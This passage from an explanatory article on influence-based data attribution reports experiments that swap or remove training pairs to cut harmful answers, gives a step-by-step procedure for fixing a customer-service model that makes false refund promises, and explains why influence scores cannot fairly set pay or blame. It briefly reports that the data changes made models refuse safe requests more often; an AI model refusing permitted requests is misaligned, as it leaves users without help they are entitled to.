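Swapping the top-ranked pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers by 5.97 percentage points, but swapping random pairs lowered it by 2.67, so only the remaining 3.3 points are evidence that the ranking found the right data. Swapping either set also made the model worse at mathematics and more likely to refuse safe requests. Removing pairs instead of swapping them reduced harmful answers slightly less, but did not make the model worse at mathematics.

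The best ranking depended on how much data Xiao and Aranguri removed. With 3,000 pairs removed, a gradient-based influence method left 3.75% harmful answers, compared with 5.13% for their own method. With 30,000 removed, the gradient-based method left 5.78%. Ranking pairs by a language model's ratings of how toxic their answers were left 3.48% and 3.61%, so this is worth trying before building an influence index. At this scale, though, the ratings cost about $500, compared with $320 for the gradients and $30 for the activations.

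### A working procedure

Suppose a company's customer-service model sometimes promises refunds that the company does not offer. The experiments above suggest the following steps.

1. Define the behaviour with a set of test questions and a rule for marking the answers, and keep half of the questions for the final test. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from the question's average. This cancels what good and bad answers have in common, such as the subject of refunds.
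2. Score the training data using the model that needs fixing. Make a second ranking with a cheap method, such as keyword search or a language model's ratings.
3. Read the top examples from both rankings, along with some random ones. Group near-duplicates together, since removing one copy may do nothing.
4. Remove examples that teach only the unwanted behaviour, and rewrite those that also teach something useful. A conversation that explains the refund process correctly but ends with a false promise needs only a new ending.
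5. Retrain from the same starting point with several seeds. Train a control group in which the same number of random examples, of similar total length, receives the same treatment.
6. Run the questions kept for the final test, then check for side effects. The model might now refuse refunds that customers are owed.

Suppose the model makes false promises in 12% of its answers. The rate falls to 7% after removing 500 chosen examples and to 11% after removing 500 random ones, so choosing the examples accounts for four points of the five-point drop. With six runs of each kind and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the standard error of the difference is $1.5\sqrt{2/6}$, or about 0.87 points, so a four-point difference is very unlikely to be training noise. If the ranking that takes less compute lowers the rate as much, the company doesn't need influence scores for this problem.

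### Why scores are unfit for payment or blame

Removing a few hundred examples can work even if many individual scores are wrong, but paying each contributor by score requires every score to be right. In the 2,550-run test on GPT2-small, the scores put about a third of pairs of sequences in the wrong order, so a company that paid by those scores would often pay the less useful contributor more.

The scores also depend on choices that contributors don't make. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from different seeds of the same model. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one pair of examples in five would change order under another seed. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. The choice of test questions also affects the scores, and a contributor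 who knew the questions could earn more by submitting text that imitates them.

Influence scores don't measure responsibility, so they can't establish who is to blame for a model's fault. In Xiao and Aranguri's case, 20 language models wrote the answers, and an automated grader chose which to mark as preferred. A high score could identify a pair that encouraged the fault, but not whether to blame the model that wrote the harmful answer, the grader that preferred it, or the developers who trained on the result without checking it.
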